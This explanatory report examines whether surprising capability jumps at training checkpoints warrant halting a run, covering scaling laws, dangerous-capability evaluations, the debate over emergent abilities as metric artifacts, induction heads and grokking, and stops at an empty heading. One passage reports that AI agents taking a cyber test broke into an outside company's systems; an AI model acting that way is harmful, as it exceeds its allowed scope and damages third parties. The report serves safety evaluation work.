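# Unexpected capability jumps in training checkpoints as grounds for an immediate halt

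## Checkpoints, forecasts and the argument for halting on a surprise

The developer of a large AI model saves copies of it at intervals during training and tests some of them. Most copies score a little higher than the one before. Occasionally, one scores far higher than its predecessor or than anyone had predicted. Some people who work on AI safety think the developer should then stop the run immediately, before finding out what else the model can do. Understanding their claim requires a rough idea of how training works and of the different things "jump" can mean.

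### Training, checkpoints and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the slow process of adjusting them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of what current models can do.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, and at every point the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Each round of prediction and adjustment is a training step. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet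 very good at acting as an assistant.

Later stages refine the base model. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the most important of these for surprises. In RL, the model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, so nobody has to grade them by hand. Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from these later stages, and from extra computing while the model is in use, rather than from bigger models alone. A surprising score can therefore appear during pretraining or RL.

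A checkpoint is a copy of all the model's weights at one moment of training. It is a complete working model, so engineers can load it onto other machines and test it while training continues. By the time the results are in, however, the model in training has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, illustrates current practice. The company tested several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, during training. It then judged the level of risk from the version it planned to release and the trend leading up to it. Such a trend is meaningful only if the tests stay the same. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses this for the reinforcement learning stage, where prompt formatting or software settings alone can change a reasoning score.

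The cheapest thing to measure at a checkpoint is its loss, the model's average error in predicting text that it did not train on. Before each token the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over N tokens

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. If the probability is one quarter, the loss is 1.39, which is worse.

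*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model's loss falls predictably when developers increase model size, data and computing together. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line across several orders of magnitude. The fitted curve is called a scaling law. Its simplest form is L = a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the training compute (the total amount of arithmetic), and a and b are fitted constants. If b were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent. A developer can fit the curve to small, cheap runs and use it to predict the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. Ganguli and colleagues think this is a large part of why companies are willing to spend so much on a single model.

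Customers and people worried about danger care about a model's downstream capability, meaning what it can do on a task, rather than its loss. The two go together on average, but only loosely in any one case. Ganguli and colleagues compare loss to climate and downstream capability to weather, because seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day. Any single task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely changes. Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and they disagree about how many such cases are real.

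### Testing a checkpoint for dangerous abilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists abilities worth testing for, including cyberattack, help with acquiring weapons, deception, persuasion and the ability to build other AI systems. It also proposes that before a big run, the developer test weaker models and try to forecast what the planned model will score, then repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. If the results were concerning enough, the developer would pause, and could then study the cause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' safety policies now commonly provide for tests during training.

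Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder than ordinary benchmarking, which measures whether a model can do a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a dangerous-capability test must assess how the model's performance changes a credible path to harm. For example, a model might answer virology questions very well and still leave a would-be attacker unable to do the laboratory work.

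Anthropic's biological testing shows what this involves. The first problem is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens scores badly on a test about them, whatever its ability, so for several tests Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint without the training that makes the model refuse. In the automated tests that followed, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic had decided in advance that any score above 0.80 was notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.221. Specialists then tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated how much it added on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2.

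From this evidence, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed two danger thresholds, which are levels of a specified capability at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are needed. The lower one is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known kind of weapon. The higher one is the ability to replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treated the model as past the lower threshold but short of the higher one. The model had beaten several of the automated test marks relevant to the higher threshold, but reviewers had found its original ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor. A danger threshold is seldom a number on a single test, so someone has to judge whether a model has crossed it, using test scores as evidence.

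Cyber testing relies more on tasks that a machine can grade. In ExploitBench, a public test that Anthropic used, the model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. The grader checks 16 steps, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 steps per attempt.

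In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to make such a decision about a model still in development. Under its policy, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only the goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that after a few days of internal tests on the upcoming model Astra, the company could not rule out that it had reached this threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but kept testing. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen those flaws during training, so the company built a new test from 20 more recent ones. It also had experts test the model against a hardened browser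 and operating system. On September 1, about three and a half weeks after the first report, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold.

### Three kinds of surprise

OpenAI's trigger was a danger threshold, so it would have applied even if all of the company's engineers had predicted the result. People who talk about an "unexpected jump" may mean that a model has crossed such a threshold, or they may mean one of two other things.

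A *sudden gain* is a rise between two consecutive checkpoints that is much larger than the usual rise and the measurement noise. A *gain beyond forecast* is a score above the upper end of a range recorded before the test, whether the model reached it suddenly or steadily. *Crossing a danger threshold* depends only on where the score stands relative to a fixed line.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A developer is training three models and gives each the same test of hacking skill. It forecasts that each model will score 40 percent at one checkpoint, with a range of 33 to 47. It has set the danger threshold at 60 percent, a single number for simplicity. Scores normally rise about three points from one checkpoint to the next, and repeating a test on the same checkpoint shifts the result by a point or two.

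| | Previous checkpoint | This checkpoint | Sudden gain | Beyond forecast | Past the danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 30 | 52 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run B | 37 | 40 | No | No | Not yet; reaches 61 seven checkpoints later |
| Run C | 18 | 41 | Yes | No | No |

Run A is the kind of unexpected jump most people picture. It rises 22 points and lands 5 points above the top of the forecast range, still 8 points below the danger threshold. Run C rises 23 points, but the forecast included that jump because the developer's smaller models had all made it at the same stage. Run B gains three points a checkpoint, as forecast, and is past 60 after seven more checkpoints.

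An alarm triggered by sudden jumps in capability would go off for Runs A and C but not for Run B, the only one of the three that reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. An alarm triggered by departures from the forecast would go off only for Run A. One triggered by the danger threshold would go off only when Run B reached it.

The example leaves out one combination, the slow overshoot. Suppose a model scores 25 and is forecast to gain three points per checkpoint, but gains five. No single step looks alarming, but after five checkpoints the model is at 50 instead of the forecast 40. Whether 50 counts as a surprise depends on the width of the forecast range. It does if the range was 33 to 47. If a more timid forecaster had chosen 25 to 60, neither this model's result nor Run A's would count as a surprise.

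### Sudden along which axis?

Whether a capability gain looks sudden also depends on the graph's horizontal axis. Suppose a developer tests its model every 10,000 training steps and, halfway through the run, doubles the amount of text in each step. The model then receives twice as much compute between tests. If an ability improves in proportion to compute and had been gaining three points per checkpoint, it will now gain six. Its curve will bend sharply upward if plotted against steps, even though it would be a straight line if plotted against compute.

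Plotting an ability against loss also distorts the picture. The second half of a training run doubles the compute used so far, and with the illustrative exponent of 0.05, a doubling lowers the loss by only about 3 percent. If the loss within the run follows that curve, an ability that improves steadily throughout the second half will seem to jump, because all of that improvement falls within a narrow range of loss.

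Whether a gain in accuracy looks abrupt can depend on the scale used for model size. Ganguli and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored under 1 percent on three-digit addition at every size below 6 billion parameters (weights, in effect), 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. They present this as an abrupt change, and it is one on the usual logarithmic axis, where accuracy rises by a little over 20 points per tenfold increase in size between 6 billion and 13 billion parameters and by about 64 points per tenfold increase after that. On a linear axis, the earlier rise is the steeper one, at about one point per billion parameters compared with less than half a point later. These are also separate models of different sizes, so the results are little evidence of how any one of them improved during its own training.

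Capabilities can also be tracked over calendar time. Anthropic plots its models by release date on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was clearly above the earlier trend line. Later models have stayed about as far above it, which Anthropic interprets as a one-time shift upward rather than a lasting change in the rate of progress. This kind of graph can show that a model arrived ahead of schedule, but it has only one point per model, so it can't show whether any capability jumped during that model's training.

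Which axis to use depends on the purpose. Forecasters prefer compute or loss because scaling laws are written in those terms. A safety team that has to react in time needs to measure the change in hours and days. On any axis, how sudden a gain looks also depends on how often the developer tests. Run A's 22-point gain looks like a leap between two checkpoints, but if those checkpoints were a week apart, daily tests might have shown a climb of about three points a day.

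### The argument for stopping

*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) starts from a similar point. This short LessWrong forum post makes about the plainest case for stopping on a surprise. Hillebrandt worries that developers watch the loss, which is easy to measure, but rarely test for real abilities, which can lag behind the loss and then appear late in a run. Better algorithms and data add to the problem because their effects are harder to predict than those of more chips. Hillebrandt therefore recommends that a developer with a new method first train a model with far less compute than the leading model used, then stop and check its abilities. If the small model already beats the leading one, big jumps in capability lie ahead.

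In the full run, Hillebrandt would have automatic tests run increasingly often once training passes 10²² arithmetic operations, with a statistical check on whether an apparent break in the curve is more than chance. If the tests find a break, or early results suggest that the model will far outperform the best existing one, "we must autostop training". The first trigger is a sudden gain, and the second is close to a gain beyond forecast. Neither requires the model to have crossed a danger threshold, whereas Shevlane and colleagues describe a pause triggered by a result that is worrying in itself.

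To get from "this checkpoint surprised us" to "stop the run now", the argument needs five premises:

1. **The gain is real.** The model can do something it could not do before, and the higher score does not come from a new prompt, a change in scoring or test questions that leaked into the training data.
2. **A trustworthy forecast did not foresee it.** Someone wrote down a range in advance, using a method with a decent record, and the score landed above it.
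3. **An unforeseen gain makes danger more likely.** Take two models that both score 52, where the forecast for one was 50 and for the other 40. The premise holds that the second is more likely to be dangerous, or soon to become so, than the first.
4. **Waiting for ordinary review would be too late.** Serious harm could happen, or become impossible to prevent, in the time it takes to repeat the tests, call in experts and reach a decision while training continues.
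5. **Stopping would reduce the danger at acceptable cost.** The danger has to be of a kind that more training makes worse, or that people can use the time to fix, and the gain in safety has to be worth the idle chips and the delay.

The argument depends most on the third premise, because without it a surprise is evidence only about the forecaster. The premise is also easy to confuse with the weaker claim that high scores are dangerous. That claim may well be true, but a developer can act on high scores whether or not anyone predicted them.

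How much the fifth premise requires depends on the kind of stop. A *freeze* is a short stop with a fixed end, long enough to repeat and extend the tests. A *halt* lasts until stated conditions are met. OpenAI did something like each in August 2026, after agents taking one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. It paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it hardened its infrastructure. It held back some larger RL runs for longer, until new safety and security requirements were in place, and restarted a large one on August 28. OpenAI was responding to an actual break-in, so this is not a precedent for stopping on a surprising score, but it shows that a leading developer can stop and restart large runs.

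### Why people find it plausible

Much of the argument's appeal comes from what *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls the unexpected capabilities problem: dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. The paper notes that overall performance has tended to improve steadily with more compute, data and parameters, while particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved quite suddenly. Those skills are harmless, but the fear is that skill at designing a pathogen could arrive in the same way.

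A model's capabilities are also hard to detect. A general-purpose model can attempt more tasks than anyone could test, and its abilities depend partly on how people use it. Users of earlier models found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised performance, and tools such as search engines can raise it further. A test result is therefore closer to a lower bound on a model's abilities than to a full account of them. Someone who already believes this will take an unexpected jump in one measured skill as a hint that unmeasured skills may have jumped too.

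The worry about time also has some support. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model before its release, so a dangerous checkpoint is a risk as soon as it exists. Testing is risky too, because a cyber test gives the model tools and something to attack. At Hugging Face, the harm happened during the test, before reviewers had a score. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. An automatic stop is one way out of that dilemma for people who fear acting too late more than acting too early.

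Hillebrandt cites the unexpected capabilities problem by name and bases a rule for stopping a training run on it. Anderljung and colleagues propose broader remedies, namely risk assessments, outside scrutiny of models and possibly licences for developers. They also suggest that the most advanced models may need stricter practices, such as avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation to the next.

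## Emergent abilities and the claim that they are artifacts of scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues, did much to popularize the idea that language models gain abilities suddenly. Under its definition, which has become the usual one, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it but larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The debate about jumps concerns only this meaning. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy institute at Georgetown University, describes a looser one, in which all of a neural network's abilities are emergent because nobody programs them in and they are "discovered, not designed".

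### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei and colleagues collected results from several families of models and plotted score against training compute for each task, with one point per model. On the emergent tasks, scores stay at the level of random guessing across a wide range of compute and then rise well above it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models began to succeed at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training, and Google's LaMDA models at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

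Two of the survey's authors labelled 67 of the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, as emergent and 58 as smoothly improving. On most of the others, either every model scored at chance or the results fitted neither label.

Word in Context, a test in the survey where a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how badly people can be misled when scores stay flat as models grow. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance. Techniques for improving a model's performance can also work only at larger scales. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only models trained with about 10²³ operations or more, and one method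 of training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Like the GPT-3 addition results, though, these graphs compare separate finished models, which weakens them as evidence about checkpoints. The points are also far apart. DeepMind's Chinchilla models go from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion with nothing in between, and the larger one used 66 times as much compute. A score that climbed steadily through that gap would still look like a jump on the graph. Abilities also don't appear at a fixed model size. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks that larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models, trained with more compute, could not do.

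### How scoring can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposes that many of these jumps are artifacts of the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Some metrics make steady improvement look like a jump.

Their argument starts from the loss. Since the loss on a single token is −ln p, the probability of the right token is p = e^(−loss). If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer is n tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, then

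accuracy ≈ pⁿ

For answers ten tokens long, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Answers entirely right | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The largest gain in p, from 0.50 to 0.80, raises accuracy by only 11 points, while the smaller gain from 0.80 to 0.99 raises it by almost 80. Someone who sees only the middle column will conclude that the model suddenly learned the task near the end. The last column falls linearly as p rises. It approximates what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the answer.

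In practice, token errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gets the first digits of a sum right has probably added correctly, so the remaining digits are more likely to be right. When mistakes cluster like this, accuracy is higher than pⁿ and the curve is less steep. If a model always got either all the tokens right or all of them wrong, accuracy would equal p and the artifact would vanish. The formula shows that scoring can produce a jump, but not how much of any particular jump it explains.

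By a rough estimate, GPT-3's accuracy per digit on three-digit addition does not take off at the largest model, although its scores on whole sums seem to. If we treat each sum as three independent digits, the chance of getting a digit right is the cube root of the score. That chance is no more than 22 percent at 6 billion parameters, 43 percent at 13 billion and 93 percent at 175 billion. For each tenfold increase in size, it rises by at least 64 percentage points between 6 and 13 billion parameters and by 44 between 13 and 175 billion.

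A small test makes the problem worse, because a model whose true accuracy is 0.1 percent will usually score zero on 100 questions, the same score as a model that has learned nothing.

The formula does not cover multiple-choice tests, where the model gets a point if it gives the right option the highest probability. A model that gives the right option 30 percent and a wrong one 31 percent gets nothing, but it would get full marks if the two figures were swapped. When many questions are close to a tie, a small general improvement can raise the score a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues offer the Brier score as an alternative. It averages the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so small changes in probability count.

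### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. When they counted only exact answers, scores on longer answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models got larger. Scores improved steadily with size when they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

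Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, object to both halves of this. They first argue that counting tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. That is true, but it matters less if the count serves only to track progress. Their more damaging objection is that the graph showing smooth accuracy with more test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, and on the longer answers accuracy still climbs from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent at the largest model. Better statistics show that the small models were not at zero, but the steep rise remains. The data include no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so they cannot settle whether that rise was gradual on either metric.

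For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if a jump comes from the model and the task, it should appear under any sensible metric. In a list of emergent cases that Wei had labelled by hand, they found only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92 percent of the cases came from either exact match, where the whole answer must be right, or the usual multiple-choice score. The artifact theory predicts this pattern, but the figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics, because very common metrics would account for most of the jumps whatever caused them.

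Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test, changing the metric but keeping the model the same. When they used the Brier score to rescore the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped, the jumps disappeared. They also warn that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few will look emergent by chance.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the count jumped for some cutoffs. Networks that recognised handwritten characters also improved smoothly when scored on one character at a time, but abruptly when they had to get several right together. Because the underlying improvement was smooth,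 these experiments show that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps in language models.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They took three emergent tasks that require written answers and rescored them with every metric BIG-Bench provides, including several that give partial credit. The jumps remained. On six emergent tasks, they also found that the loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was stuck at chance. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, since the small models were getting better in a way that accuracy did not show. But on the three of these tasks that required written answers, the loss curve bent at about the model size where accuracy took off, so something besides the scoring may have changed there.

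On the multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one as models grew. The two losses diverged only at a certain size, and accuracy rose as they did. A model can apparently get better at predicting what an answer looks like before it can tell which answer is right, so a smooth measure of the first ability gives little warning of the second.

In a larger experiment on the same question, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 sets of questions. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set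 of school maths problems), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size, and then improved.

To rule out a metric artifact, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models assigned to the right option stayed flat until the same turning point. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before it, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement does not reflect greater ability. On a test where each of four options is right equally often, a model that always answers A with total confidence scores 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. The early improvement could therefore come from models learning to be less confident. Du and colleagues suspect that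 the same thing explains the vanishing LaMDA jumps because, if they have reconstructed the scoring correctly, only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on those tasks.

This is the best evidence here that a turning point can be real, partly because it comes from checkpoints within training runs. However, Du and colleagues applied the continuous metrics to the two exams but not to the maths problems, where a model has to get the whole answer right and the pⁿ effect could still apply. They also found a change of slope rather than a leap. Berti and colleagues describe the scores as improving abruptly, whereas Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is low enough. A developer who tested every checkpoint would see the score rise slightly above chance and then a little further.

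Such a turning point can produce what this report calls a gain beyond forecast without a sudden gain. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these models stayed close to chance on the four late-starting tests. A developer with only those runs would have forecast no improvement. Once one model has passed the turning point, forecasting becomes much easier, because a scaling law can predict when the next model trained on the same data will reach the same loss. Other developers can't use the figure of 2.2, though, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

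Other work offers evidence on both sides. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and tested how well models learned the facts. Learning changed sharply at a certain model size and at a certain proportion of biographies, and the change appeared even in the loss, which is continuous. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty and found that some flat stretches in the overall score hid changes within the groups. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones first rose, then dipped, then improved steadily. The two patterns cancelled out at first, so scoring the groups separately would have shown change well before the overall score rose sharply.

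### Thousands of models on a leaderboard

Most of this evidence comes from a few families of models. Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues summarise, looked for jumps in a much larger sample. They used two snapshots of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test scores: 1,186 models on six benchmarks, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They fitted curves relating score to model size, allowing for differences in architecture. The curves were continuous and often wavy, and none of the 12 benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues describe. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores declined on three of the harder ones.

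These results are good evidence against a general law that abilities switch on at a certain size, but much weaker evidence about what will happen in a single run. Suppose that 100 families of models each jump from 0 to 80 percent on some test, but at 100 different sizes because their training data differ. The average will rise gently even though every family jumped. The fitting method adds to the smoothness because it is designed to produce smooth curves, so it would show a sudden jump as a steep slope. Chance differences between runs of the same model can blur the average further. A smooth trend across thousands of models is therefore of limited help to a developer who has to explain one model's score.

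### What the model can accomplish

In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer suggests that the paper's findings may resolve one particular worry, about unpredictable models with emergent capabilities. The paper itself is more cautious, stating that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some earlier claims appear to be mirages. Readers who conclude more broadly that the jumps were never real may see no reason to stop a training run over one.

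What a model can accomplish can jump even when the model itself improves smoothly. Wei noted in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that in arithmetic, the right answer is all that matters. Many harmful tasks are like this. Suppose that a cyberattack has ten steps and that failing any one of them ends the attempt. If the model's reliability at each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the attack's success rate rises from 11 percent to 60 percent, and the user goes from probably failing to probably succeeding. A safety team could correctly attribute this jump to the metric, but it would be wrong to dismiss the danger.

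The formula understates an attacker's chances when failure has no consequences, because the attacker can try again. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 2 percent when each step works half the time, 44 percent at a reliability of 0.70 and 90 percent at 0.80. The chance of success still jumps, but at a lower level of skill. A test that allows one attempt would therefore understate the risk of an attack that a criminal can repeat many times, though it may be accurate for an attack where the first failure alerts the victim.

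Human help has a similar effect. An expert can find and fix the one bad step in a ten-step plan, so the model's usefulness to experts grows roughly in line with the average number of good steps. A novice needs the whole plan to work because they cannot make that repair. The same checkpoint might therefore bring a sudden change in what novices can do and a gradual one for experts.

The artifact theory is most useful for assessing the second premise of the argument for halting, that a trustworthy forecast did not predict the gain. Imagine a developer that records reliability per step and sees 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 at three successive checkpoints. Extending that trend gives 0.95 at the next checkpoint, which means 60 percent success on the whole task. A colleague who has only the whole-task success rates of 11, 20 and 35 percent, and who adds another 15 points, will forecast 50 percent and be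 surprised by 60. When a developer forecasts by extending an all-or-nothing score from near zero, a big miss is mathematically expected, so it is little evidence that the model is behaving strangely.

Even the better forecast leaves a lot of room for error. If per-step reliability is somewhere between 0.93 and 0.97, success on a ten-step task could be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent. On a 50-step task, the same reliabilities give 3 to 22 percent, a roughly eightfold difference. The developer also has to know which smooth measure to watch. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. In that sense, she argues, the abilities are still unpredictable.

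An average over steps can be the wrong measure too. Suppose a model performs nine of an attack's ten steps with 0.99 reliability and the last with only 0.05. Its average is about 0.90, but the whole attack works about 5 percent of the time. If training then raises the weak step to 0.95, the average rises by 9 points and the success rate rises to 87 percent. A developer who watched only the average would have had almost no warning of that jump. Tests that record each step separately, as ExploitBench does with its 16 steps, let a developer see which step limits the model's success and forecast its performance on that step.

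## Abrupt changes inside a single training run

Comparisons between finished models of different sizes can mislead a developer monitoring a single training run. A large model can have a skill that a smaller one lacks even if it learned that skill gradually over months of training. A skill can also appear suddenly in every run but not show up in a comparison of sizes, because all the finished models have it. The best-known abrupt change in language-model training is an example.

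### Induction heads

Transformers, the usual design for language models, contain many attention heads. For each token, an attention head picks out which earlier tokens to draw information from. An induction head uses this to continue patterns. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs" again, the head finds the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers, so a model with a single layer can't do it. The first head attaches to each token a record of the token before it, and the second uses those records to find the token that came after "Mrs".

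*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. This gap started below 0.15, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Since loss is −ln p, a gap of 0.4 means a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on. Except in one-layer models, the final gap was about the same across very different model sizes, so a graph of the final gap against model size would have been nearly flat.

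The change made a visible bump in the overall loss, whereas the effect of learning a skill such as arithmetic would be microscopic. It also made the models worse at some predictions, for example the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues also scored each attention head on how well it finds and continues repeated sequences. Those scores rose during the same part of training as in-context learning improved, so they gave no advance warning. A developer could still have forecast the change from smaller runs, because it came after about the same number of tokens at every model size. Like the gain in Run C in the earlier example, it was sudden but predictable. The regular timing may be partly due to the experiment's design, since nearly all the models were trained on the same text in the same order, though a few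 small models trained on other data changed in the same way.

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest for small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed the heads from small models, most of the in-context learning disappeared. When they changed the model design so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models gained in-context learning too. They did not run the removal test on their largest models.

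### Grokking and hidden progress

Sometimes a network learns its training examples perfectly, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly starts getting the new ones right. Researchers call this grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside a network during the delay. The researchers studied a tiny one-layer transformer, with roughly 230,000 weights going by its dimensions. It learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 110 + 5 = 2. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

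The finished network works much like a clock. It represents each number as a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations and reads off the result. It does this at five frequencies at once, and the right answer is the one consistent with all five.

Once they knew this, Nanda and colleagues could use two measures to track how much of the clock method was present at earlier points in training. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its output. *Excluded loss* is its error on the training sums when those five are removed, so it stays low while the network relies on memory.

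| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Inside the network | Loss on new sums | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorises the training sums | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Builds the clock method | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Sheds the memorised answers | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights towards zero during training, drives the switch from memorisation to the clock method. The clock method works with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

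The hidden measures therefore moved thousands of epochs before the test score did. But nobody could have used them as a warning during training, because computing them requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by analyzing the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure could help with the next run if that run develops the same mechanism, but even then it might not show when the drop will come. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict the timing.

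Grokking also depends on a shortage of data. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough examples, the long gap between learning the training sums and solving new ones disappeared. Training and test loss still fell sharply, but they fell together, so anyone watching the training loss would see the drop.

### Grammar in BERT

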